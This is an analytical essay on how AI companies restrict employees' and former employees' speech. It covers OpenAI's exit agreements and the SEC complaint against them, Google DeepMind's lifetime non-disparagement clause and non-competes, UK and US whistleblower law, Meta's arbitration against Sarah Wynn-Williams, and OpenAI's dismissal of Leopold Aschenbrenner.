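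The release that Vox published let employees give information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the claim that they could not report at all. But a separate paragraph barred them from disclosing proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent, and it did not repeat the exception for agencies. A nervous employee could easily have concluded that she needed permission to report.

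The release also made her waive any money from claims that an agency pursued on her behalf. One passage limited the waiver to money from OpenAI, which would still let her collect SEC awards, but another had no such limit. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that stopped staff from collecting whistleblower awards. Judging by the published version of the release, the waiver may therefore have been the strongest part of the case, though the whistleblowers may have given the SEC other contracts with harsher terms.

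Stephen M. Kohn, the whistleblowers' attorney, called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the rule (*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, 2024). His firm asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and to make it tell past and current staff about their right to report (Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*). OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected staff who made protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms (The Decoder, *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics*).

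Members of Congress took up the issue in August. Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how often staff had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. Warren and Trahan (2024) also wrote to him about the threat to vested equity. Grassley later introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

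No outcome of the SEC complaint appears to be public. The SEC usually investigates in private and can close a case without an announcement, so the lack of a public outcome does not mean that the agency rejected the complaint.

Even a victory would have only partly helped safety critics. The rule protects reports to the SEC of possible securities law violations, so it could cover a researcher who reported that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety tests. It would probably not cover a researcher who reported a dangerous model if nobody had misled investors about it, and it would not let either researcher publish an essay.

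### OpenAI's policy in 2026

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and a longer version on 12 January 2026. Under the new version, staff are "always free" to report concerns to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first, and OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. The policy covers AI safety concerns, such as missing safeguards or gaps in testing before a launch, even where nobody has broken a law.

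AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the expanded policy the most comprehensive of its kind among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI suggestions, so it was partly judging how OpenAI responded to AIWI's own advice. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, also thought OpenAI had moved ahead of Anthropic.

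The policy allows much less disclosure to the public. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct and says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). The company justifies this partly by the importance of its technology to US national security. The policy's general definition of who is covered also omits former employees, although an appendix protects them where European Union law requires it.

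OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with relevant experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee. The team may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation, and it warns staff that they may not be satisfied with the result.

The letter's four requests are a useful standard for judging how far the company has moved:

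| Request in the 2024 letter | OpenAI's position by January 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No bans on criticism and no threats to vested pay | Promised in May 2024, with an exception for existing mutual clauses |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | An anonymous hotline run by its own compliance team; staff may also go to regulators |
| Freedom to raise concerns publicly without revealing trade secrets | Supports internal debate and reports to authorities, but gives no general protection for public criticism |
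| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information as a last resort | Not accepted; EU law may protect it in limited cases |

OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer exit agreement, so outsiders have to rely on its 2024 promises and on former staff to report any change. No court has ruled on the old clauses, which OpenAI withdrew before anyone challenged them in a public lawsuit. The arbitration clause would have kept most disputes private anyway. It is therefore still unclear whether a company can lawfully make vested equity depend on lifelong silence. US law does limit non-disparagement clauses in other ways, and those limits became important in Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams.

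## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Some Google DeepMind staff in London accepted a lifetime ban on criticism when they joined, whereas OpenAI put a similar ban in the papers people signed when they left. The *Washington Post* reported on the DeepMind clause on 3 November 2026. It had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google has not said how many people have the clause, and its full wording does not seem to be public.

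Former OpenAI staff could argue that they got nothing new in return for promising not to criticize the company. That argument is much weaker for DeepMind staff, who made the promise in return for a job.

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 as a research engineer and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she became increasingly troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

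After returning in August 2025, Liguori wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

She also signed the staff petition against the Pentagon contract that led Turner to resign. She stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In her resignation letter, she went beyond military work and called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

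Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google, but that she had decided to do so anyway. She had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese that "being sued by Google is different".

Her colleagues then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). They asked Google to remove it from existing contracts, because a promise not to use it would still leave them unsure what they could say.

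### What Google has offered

An executive told UK staff that Google will not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. Google has also changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends with the job. It says staff can raise concerns about safety and responsibility through internal channels. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson's statement to the *Post*: "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

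Google's concessions apply only to former staff. Current staff, apparently including new hires, still cannot criticise the company publicly. Google has a reasonable case for restricting current staff, since they owe it a duty of fidelity anyway and it can sometimes fix problems faster when they report them privately. But its internal channels did not satisfy Liguori or Turner. Both objected to contracts that the company's leaders wanted, so their experience may not show how Google handles reports of technical faults.

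Google's need to keep the lifetime ban in old contracts is less clear if it will not enforce the ban and no longer asks new hires to accept it. OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement terms by email, and Google could do something similar with a short signed letter.

Such a letter would give former staff more security than the executive's statement. Under promissory estoppel, English courts can hold a company to a clear promise not to enforce a contract if someone has relied on that promise. A former employee who publishes an essay because of Google's assurance would therefore have a good defence. But Google might be able to withdraw the assurance for future essays by giving reasonable notice. This defence would be weaker for Liguori's first interviews, because she gave them before the company announced its position.

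### Whether an unenforced clause still deters

One employee told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Wilkins (2026) also quoted the remark in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. The clause could deter people whatever Google intended, though the employee may be wrong about the motive, since companies often reuse old contract templates without much thought.

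A researcher who publishes may face a small chance of a very expensive lawsuit. In England, the loser of a civil case usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, so even a weak claim from a company as rich as Google is frightening. She gains little personally from publishing, and she can avoid the risk by keeping quiet.

Research on non-compete clauses in the United States supports the employees. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 workers and found that people with non-competes changed jobs less, even in states whose courts do not enforce them. Workers' beliefs about whether their employer would sue helped explain this. The study compared people who had signed with people who had not, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the clause from other differences between the two groups. It also measured job changes rather than criticism. Still, it makes it hard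 to argue that a clause has no effect just because nobody enforces it.

Liguori's case could support either side. She spoke out, and Google does not appear to have sued her. She now encourages others to speak out too and says people's "perception of the boundaries" differs from the real ones, according to Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026). But people who kept quiet because of the clause do not appear in the news, so her case cannot show how many there are.

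Google's assurance has probably made the clause much less frightening for former employees, but it is less help to current employees who want to warn the public now.

### The union ballot

Some DeepMind staff are also trying to unionise, mostly because of military contracts. On 12 November, after talks with Google had failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official called the company's approach an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

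Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that about 1,200 London staff would vote soon. Organisers want a collective agreement that lets people refuse certain projects, such as technology that automates killing, on ethical grounds.

Winning the ballot would not by itself remove the clause. If the law forces a UK employer to recognise a union, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to cover more. The unions could still ask Google to discuss the clause, and a large vote would make that request harder to ignore.

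### What UK law protects

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers whose criticism qualifies as a "protected disclosure", whatever their contract says. Whether it qualifies depends on what they disclose and to whom.

The worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include:

- a crime
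- a breach of a legal obligation
- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The problem can be past, present or likely to happen, and it can be outside the UK. The worker can be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. She loses the protection if she commits a crime by making the disclosure, which could matter to someone who knows classified details of a military contract.

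The Act makes it easiest for a worker to tell her employer. She can also tell a lawyer when seeking legal advice, or a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other body that the government has listed for a particular subject. To tell a prescribed person, she must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her information and allegations are substantially true. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not seem to be.

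Telling anyone else, including a journalist, is harder. The worker must believe that what she says is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three conditions:

1. She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
2. No prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.
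3. She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

If the problem is "exceptionally serious", she does not need to meet any of the three, but the other requirements still apply.

Section 43J of the Act voids any part of an agreement between a worker and her employer that "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". This applies to confidentiality clauses and bans on criticism, in both employment contracts and settlement agreements. The rest of the clause remains in force. An employee dismissed for making a protected disclosure can claim compensation without the usual upper limit, however long she has worked there.

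In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), an appeal tribunal held that a disclosure can be protected even if the worker makes it after the job ends. A lifetime ban therefore cannot stop a former DeepMind employee from making a protected disclosure.

### Three statements a researcher might make

If a DeepMind researcher in London reasonably believes that her team trained a model on patients' medical records without a lawful basis, and she reports it to the data protection regulator, her report is almost certainly protected. The regulator is a prescribed person for data protection. In a similar case in 2017, it ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The researcher does not have to tell Google first, and section 43J voids both the ban on criticism and the confidentiality clause to the extent that they would stop her from reporting.

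Now suppose she **gives a newspaper interview about a release that is lawful but risky**. Her tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and Google plans to release it anyway. Danger to health or safety is enough, even if Google is not breaking the law, but the danger has to exist already or be likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a possible breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal held that "likely" means at least probable, not merely possible.

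That is a serious problem for warnings about AI, many of which concern improbable disasters that would kill many people. If the researcher thinks the model has a 5% chance of contributing to an attack, Google could argue that an attack is unlikely. She could answer that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, and that a 5% chance of a deadly attack endangers people now. Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of "endangered", but no tribunal seems to have applied it to an AI model.

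She would also have to justify going to a newspaper. Her position is best if she first raised the test results internally and Google did nothing, which would meet the third condition. A tribunal would still ask whether the interview was reasonable, given how serious the danger was and whether she had followed the company's procedures. She should not accept a fee, and she should leave out any detail that would help an attacker, both for safety and because disclosing it would be hard to defend as reasonable.

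Finally, suppose she **attacks military contracts in general** by saying that Google should not sell AI to armed forces. The Act probably does not protect this. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to tend to show one of the listed problems, and her statement is a moral opinion about a lawful business. Much of what Liguori said is opinion of this kind, but she also said that an outside consultancy had warned Google in advance that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. That factual claim is more likely to be protected, though she would still have to meet the conditions for speaking to the media.

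Even where the Act does not apply, Google would not automatically win. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a court should generally not block publication before trial unless the company is likely to win at trial. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the *Telegraph* from publishing employees' allegations about a businessman. The employees had signed NDAs when settling their claims, and the court gave weight to the independent legal advice they had received. A DeepMind recruit who accepted a standard contract without such advice could argue that her promise deserves less weight. Google would also find it hard to prove that one essay had cost it money.

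The clause therefore mainly restricts statements of opinion and warnings about serious but unlikely risks. Both are common forms of public comment on AI safety.

### The government's plan to restrict NDAs

The UK government proposed new restrictions on NDAs in November 2026. Unless it asks Parliament for another law, it has to work within the Employment Rights Act 2025. A section of the Act would void any part of an agreement between an employer and a worker that stops the worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination at work, or about how the employer responded. Ministers can make exceptions for certain agreements, for example where the worker wants confidentiality.

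Unlike section 43J, the new section lets the worker speak to anyone, including a newspaper, without meeting the conditions for a protected disclosure. But it covers very few AI safety concerns. For example, it would let a DeepMind researcher say that her manager had harassed her because of her sex, but not that the company had skipped a safety test.

A researcher might try to connect the two by arguing that discrimination law protects a strong belief about the dangers of AI. The law covers some philosophical beliefs, and in 2009 an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify. If her belief also qualified and she suffered discrimination because of it, she could describe how the company had treated her. She still could not reveal the test results behind her belief unless the 1996 Act protected that disclosure.

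Parliament could close the gap by applying the same rule to serious safety risks. Companies would object, with some justification, that a safety report can contain trade secrets and instructions for an attack, which an accusation of harassment rarely does. A narrower rule could void only bans on criticism and leave confidentiality clauses alone. That would protect general criticism of military contracts, and it would change little for Google if the company already does not enforce the ban against former staff.

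### A year's wait before joining a rival

A DeepMind researcher who wants to do safety work at another company may face a further delay. Former employees told Business Insider that DeepMind used non-compete clauses of up to 12 months and usually kept paying people's salaries during that time (HR Grapevine, 2025). The length depended on seniority and on how important the person's work was to Google's Gemini models. Google said that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests" (TechRepublic, *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*).

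Some of the former employees called this arrangement paid garden leave, but garden leave is legally different from a non-compete. Someone on garden leave stays home on full pay during her notice period but is still an employee, so the company's outside-activity policy and her duty of fidelity still apply. Under a non-compete, which starts when the job ends, she can write her own software and publish research based on public information, but she cannot work for a competitor.

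An English court will enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Paying the employee's salary during the restriction makes it easier to defend, because she can act on her principles and still pay her rent. Google can argue that someone who knows how it trains Gemini could help a rival immediately. The best argument against a 12-month ban is that much of this knowledge is out of date within months, so a shorter ban might be enough.

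A researcher who tests Gemini for deception might want to do the same work at Anthropic. Promising to work only on safety might not help, because many non-competes bar people from joining a competitor in any similar role. To test another company's models well, she would use what she had learned from testing Gemini, and Google could reasonably worry that this included confidential methods. She would have to wait a year to start, and by then the models she had planned to study might no longer be in use.

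A university, a non-profit or the AI Security Institute would probably not count as a competitor, depending on the wording of the clause. The restriction may therefore push some safety researchers out of the leading companies. This could help independent research, although these researchers would often lose access to the unreleased models they need for their work.

The same non-compete clause would be void in California, and since 2024 the state has applied its ban on such clauses to contracts signed elsewhere. A London researcher who moved to San Francisco could ask a California court to reject her non-compete, but an English court might still order her to obey it.

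Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, told DeepMind staff "don't sign these contracts". Microsoft competes with Google for the same people, so he was not a neutral adviser. In November 2025 the UK government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes. One option was to ban them only for people below a certain salary, which would not help most AI researchers.

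## Meta's arbitration case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta is holding Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, to a ban on criticising the company. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered her to stop criticising it and to stop promoting *Careless People*, her memoir of working there. Google has such a ban too, but says it will not enforce it against former staff.

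Wynn-Williams was a policy executive, not an AI researcher, and her book is mostly about how Facebook's leaders behaved. But a researcher who signed the same contract could face the same private hearing, the same kind of order and the same penalties. The researcher would also lack some of Wynn-Williams's best defences, which depend on allegations of sexual harassment.

### What she signed

Facebook, now Meta, fired Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. The agreement's non-disparagement clause, as quoted in her complaint in *Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms* (2026), bars "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products, its management or her time there. She may give good-faith opinions as part of a later job, but only if they are not disparaging and use no confidential information.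 In return, Facebook promised not to publish critical statements about her.

In August 2026, Meta told a court that Wynn-Williams had agreed to arbitrate disputes like this one when she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress. She was still being treated for life-threatening complications of childbirth and needed to keep health insurance for herself and two young children. She had also paid more than $300,000 of executives' travel costs and other business expenses herself, and says she could be reimbursed only if she signed. By her account, Facebook then refused to repay about $311,000, which released her from her own promises.

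Unlike OpenAI's exit agreement, Meta's contract provided new money in exchange for Wynn-Williams's silence, which makes it easier to defend. A court may also ask why she kept the payment for years if she signed under duress. The unpaid expenses could be a better argument, if she can prove Meta owed them.

### Two accounts of the book

Wynn-Williams alleges that her supervisor, Joel Kaplan, sexually harassed her for several years, and that Facebook fired her while she was gathering evidence about him. She also alleges that the company:

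- offered the Chinese government access to users' data in the hope of entering the market
- targeted teenagers with advertisements when they felt worthless
- failed to deal with hate speech in Myanmar before the mass killings of 2017

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the book a mix of old claims and "false accusations about our executives", according to NZ Herald. He said the company had fired Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation at the time found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

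In May 2025 Heidi Swartz, the Meta lawyer who had dismissed Wynn-Williams, gave a fuller account in an open letter. Swartz wrote that Wynn-Williams made her allegations only after learning that the company could no longer ignore her performance problems. Swartz also accused her of making off-colour jokes and of withholding evidence because she feared an investigation into her own behaviour. The letter called Kaplan's conduct "above reproach". Facebook had cleared him in July 2017, but Wynn-Williams says this was before she could submit her evidence.

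Meta also says she concealed the book project and avoided the publishing industry's normal fact-checking, while her publisher, Macmillan, says it vetted the book thoroughly.

### From filing to order in five days

Macmillan announced the book on 5 March 2025. Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher the next day about possible defamation. On 7 March, Meta began arbitration against Wynn-Williams, Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron, and asked for an emergency order to stop publication.

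The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book went on sale in the United States. Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta sent the notice to a defunct email address, then delivered the resulting order to an address she used.

On 12 March, Gowen ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, make no further critical comments about Meta and retract earlier ones where she could. He had no power over the publishers, because they had not signed the severance agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

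Wynn-Williams asked the arbitrator to withdraw the order, and he refused on 31 March. According to her complaint, he suggested that she could not even talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her claims in public. On 9 April she testified to a US Senate subcommittee about Meta's foreign dealings. Meta declined to say whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony.

### Why truth did not matter

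Meta accused Wynn-Williams of breaking a contract that forbade critical comments whether or not they were true. She could have won a defamation case by proving that what she wrote was true, but here Gowen only had to consider whether she had probably broken the contract. KQED quoted his finding that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits" of its contract claim. His order applies "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false".

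The order did not find that the book was false or defamatory, but Stone said it "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published". Fortune (2025) quoted Macmillan's reply that the order "makes no reference to the claims within Careless People".

A researcher who could prove that her former employer released a model before finishing its safety tests would be in the same position. Her evidence would defeat a defamation claim but not a claim under a clause like this one, which explicitly covers the company's products.

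### The price of each breach

Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus other damages and any income from the book that it can link to the breaches. If the researcher had signed a contract with the same penalty and an arbitrator counted ten critical statements as ten breaches, she would owe $500,000 for one essay. She could argue that the penalty is unreasonable, but only after publishing.

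In March 2026 Meta also asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of Gowen's order. It objected to events in Britain where Wynn-Williams had spoken about subjects such as AI and digital warfare. As evidence, Meta cited other people at these events who had referred to the book or held copies, and publicity material that had shown it. Wynn-Williams says she never mentioned Meta or the book.

A second arbitrator, who is handling the full case, left the request open. In April he said that Wynn-Williams would probably violate the order by appearing at an event if she knew or should have known that her presence would encourage book sales. At the Hay Festival in Wales on 31 May, she sat on a panel and said nothing. Meta then requested further sanctions, partly because the other panellists were critics of the company, and asked for advance notice of her public appearances.

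Part of this case is specific to selling a book. Meta can reasonably argue that an author promotes her book whenever she draws attention to herself, while a researcher who publishes a free essay has no sales to promote. But the researcher might still turn down conference invitations if each appearance could lead to another request for sanctions.

### The state of the case

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June 2026. She wants the court to cancel the order, stop the arbitration and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. Meta responded that she was trying "to use the legal process to sell books" (Ortutay, 2026, *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'*). Meta also said that an arbitrator had already ruled that the book broke her agreement. That overstates Gowen's ruling, which found only that Meta was likely to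 win.

Wynn-Williams (2026) argues in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the order violates the First Amendment. Courts very rarely forbid speech before anyone has decided whether it is unlawful, and she says an arbitrator cannot grant an order that a court could not.

Meta's best answer is probably that Wynn-Williams gave up her right to criticise it. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a man from suing newspapers that had broken a promise not to name him. But that case concerned damages, so she may have a better chance of getting the order lifted than of avoiding damages.

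She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration if they agreed to it before the dispute arose. Meta can reply that this dispute is about her broken promise, and that she signed the agreement after the alleged harassment. An AI researcher with no harassment claim could not use this law, although Congress is considering a similar protection for AI whistleblower claims.

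Finally, Wynn-Williams says she relied on Meta's public statements. In 2018, Meta said it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022, it told shareholders that it did not require employment agreements that would stop staff "from discussing workplace conduct". Neither statement clearly covered severance agreements already signed, and neither mentioned criticism of products. A researcher therefore cannot safely assume that a general announcement releases her from her own contract.

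The full arbitration hearing was due in October 2026, but no outcome appears to be public. Gowen's order was still in force in late November, and the lawsuit was still pending.

### The Orwell lecture

On 26 November 2026 Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London. She could not discuss her own case, so she spoke about how powerful people use NDAs to control what the public hears. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* quotes her as saying that anyone facing a company with a large legal department is "one person against a building full of lawyers".

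Turning to AI, she argued that parliaments, the press and the courts are all outside the companies, and said, "The people who know are on the inside." She said that the industry has learned to "buy silence by contract", that courts enforce the contracts, and that the public relies on the silenced people to warn it about the industry's most dangerous product. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarised a *Guardian* report.

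Wynn-Williams welcomed the UK government's plan to restrict NDAs but wanted a much wider ban that would also apply to existing agreements. Her argument is persuasive for clauses that forbid criticism, but less so for NDAs that protect model weights or hazardous findings.

### The National Labor Relations Act

US law restricts non-disparagement clauses mostly to protect people who speak about how their employer treats its staff. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. They can use this right in public, for example by telling a reporter about unsafe working hours.

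In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, considered a Michigan hospital's offer of severance to 11 employees if they promised, among other things, not to make statements that could harm its image. The Board held that merely offering such a broad agreement was illegal because it could discourage employees from using their rights under the Act. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result on narrower grounds, without deciding whether the Board was right to change its earlier rule.

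*McLaren Macomb* has since lost much of its official support. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had applied it broadly. The Board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of that year. When it regained a quorum in December 2025, the decision was still in force, but the Board had a Republican majority that could overrule it. A researcher should check that the decision has not been overruled before relying on it.

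The Act also excludes supervisors, defined as people who use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. Wynn-Williams argues in her complaint that she was not one because she needed executives' approval to hire and spend. That may be hard to prove for a director who had led regional teams. A researcher who only runs experiments is probably covered, but the head of a safety team may not be, even though they are likely to know more about a release.

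An essay saying that a model is dangerous to the public would probably not qualify for protection. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board refused to protect nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the residents rather than their own working conditions. The researcher would have a better case if she and her colleagues complained that managers punished people for reporting failed tests, because that complaint is about how the company treats its staff. The rest of the essay might still be unprotected.

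*McLaren Macomb* could indirectly help an AI employee who publishes an essay about a model. If a clause in her agreement is illegal because it also bans discussion of working conditions, she can argue that the company may not enforce any of it, even against the essay. Wynn-Williams makes a similar argument, citing a 2024 labour board case against Meta. But a court might remove only the illegal part and enforce the rest.

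### The Speak Out Act

The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes some NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual harassment or assault. It applies only to clauses agreed to before the dispute arose, so it mostly affects contracts people sign when they start a job. Companies can still ask for silence in a later settlement.

The Act would let the researcher say that her manager had harassed her, even if her employment contract forbade all criticism, but it would not protect her for saying that the manager had released a dangerous model.

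### California's rules

California's rules cover more subjects. The Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, forbids separation agreements that stop people from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", including harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee reasonably believes is illegal. The employer must also tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. California places similar limits on non-disparagement terms required as a condition of employment.

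The Act exempts negotiated settlements of claims that an employee has already filed, including through the company's internal complaints process. Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure separately covers settlements of claims filed in court or with a government agency. It voids terms that hide the facts of harassment, discrimination or related retaliation, but the parties may keep the payment amount secret.

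Wynn-Williams relies on the Silenced No More Act, but she signed her agreement more than four years before it took effect. California courts usually apply new laws to old contracts only if the legislature clearly intended it. A researcher who signs an agreement now would not have this problem.

She would still need to show she was disclosing something illegal. If the company released a model after lying to a regulator about its tests, she could argue that the Act protects her account of the lie. The company might answer that misconduct over a product is not an unlawful act "in the workplace". The broad definition supports her argument, but courts do not seem to have settled the question for AI releases.

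If the release was legal but she thinks it was reckless, the Act probably does not protect her essay. California separately protects employees who disclose working conditions, but a model's danger to the public is not normally a working condition.

A researcher has the most bargaining power before she signs a severance agreement. She can refuse it, or ask the company to limit the non-disparagement clause to statements she knows are false. The narrower clause would still protect the company against the kind of lies Meta accuses Wynn-Williams of telling, but leave the researcher free to criticise a model release honestly.

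## Dismissal for sharing information: OpenAI and xAI

A company can dismiss current staff, which is quicker than going to an arbitrator, as Meta had to do to silence Sarah Wynn-Williams because she no longer worked there. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he showed a safety document to outside researchers. In 2025, xAI threatened to fire Benjamin De Kraker over a post that ranked AI models, and he resigned. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

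### Leopold Aschenbrenner's safety document

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear at the time what either had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his account that June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he had spent a day on a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then used his work account to share the document with three outside researchers for feedback. It still linked to internal slides, but outsiders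 could not open them.

He says that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to one line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 without setting dates for preparedness. He answered that the company had already announced a four-year planning horizon for the superalignment team. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also noted that this timeline was public. That answers only part of the charge, since a research team's target is not quite the same as a company's internal forecast. The remark about preparedness may also have been new to outsiders, though it sounds more embarrassing to OpenAI than valuable to a competitor.

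OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he did not at first remember who had received the document. He says he had forgotten because sharing safety ideas this way was "totally normal". The company still had a fair point, since it cannot contain a leak if the employee does not know who has the information.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before his first equity was due to vest. The company offered him close to $1 million of that equity anyway if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. Because he had not yet earned the equity, the offer was closer to severance than OpenAI's threat to take back equity that Daniel Kokotajlo had already earned.

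### The memo to the board

Aschenbrenner believes a second document mattered more. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or key research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, and after a security incident he sent it to a couple of board members. OpenAI's HR department then gave him an official warning.

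Aschenbrenner says that when the company fired him, it told him this earlier warning was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning" for the leak. He also says a company lawyer had asked him about his views on AGI and whether his team was loyal to the company.

OpenAI denies that the memo led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. A spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from the *New York Times*. CryptoSlate quoted more of the statement, in which OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had told the board about the incident before he joined. But Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened after he wrote the memo, so he and OpenAI may have meant different incidents.

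Both accounts of the dismissal could be partly true. OpenAI may have objected strongly to his taking his concerns to the board, but not to the concerns themselves. That would still worry anyone who thinks a board should hear about weak security from the people who notice it. No dismissal letter or internal record that would settle the matter appears to be public.

### What the trade secret immunity covers

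A federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives whistleblowers immunity for some disclosures of trade secrets. The immunity is in section 1833(b) of title 18, which follows the main offence in the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023). Outside court, a disclosure has to meet three conditions:

1. The person makes it in confidence.
2. It goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
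3. Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers documents that a person files in court under seal, which the public cannot read. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they keep it under seal.

The immunity would not have applied to Aschenbrenner's disclosure, even if every line of the document had been a trade secret, because his outside readers were neither officials nor lawyers and he wanted their opinion of his ideas, not an investigation. Asking them to keep the document private would have met only the first condition.

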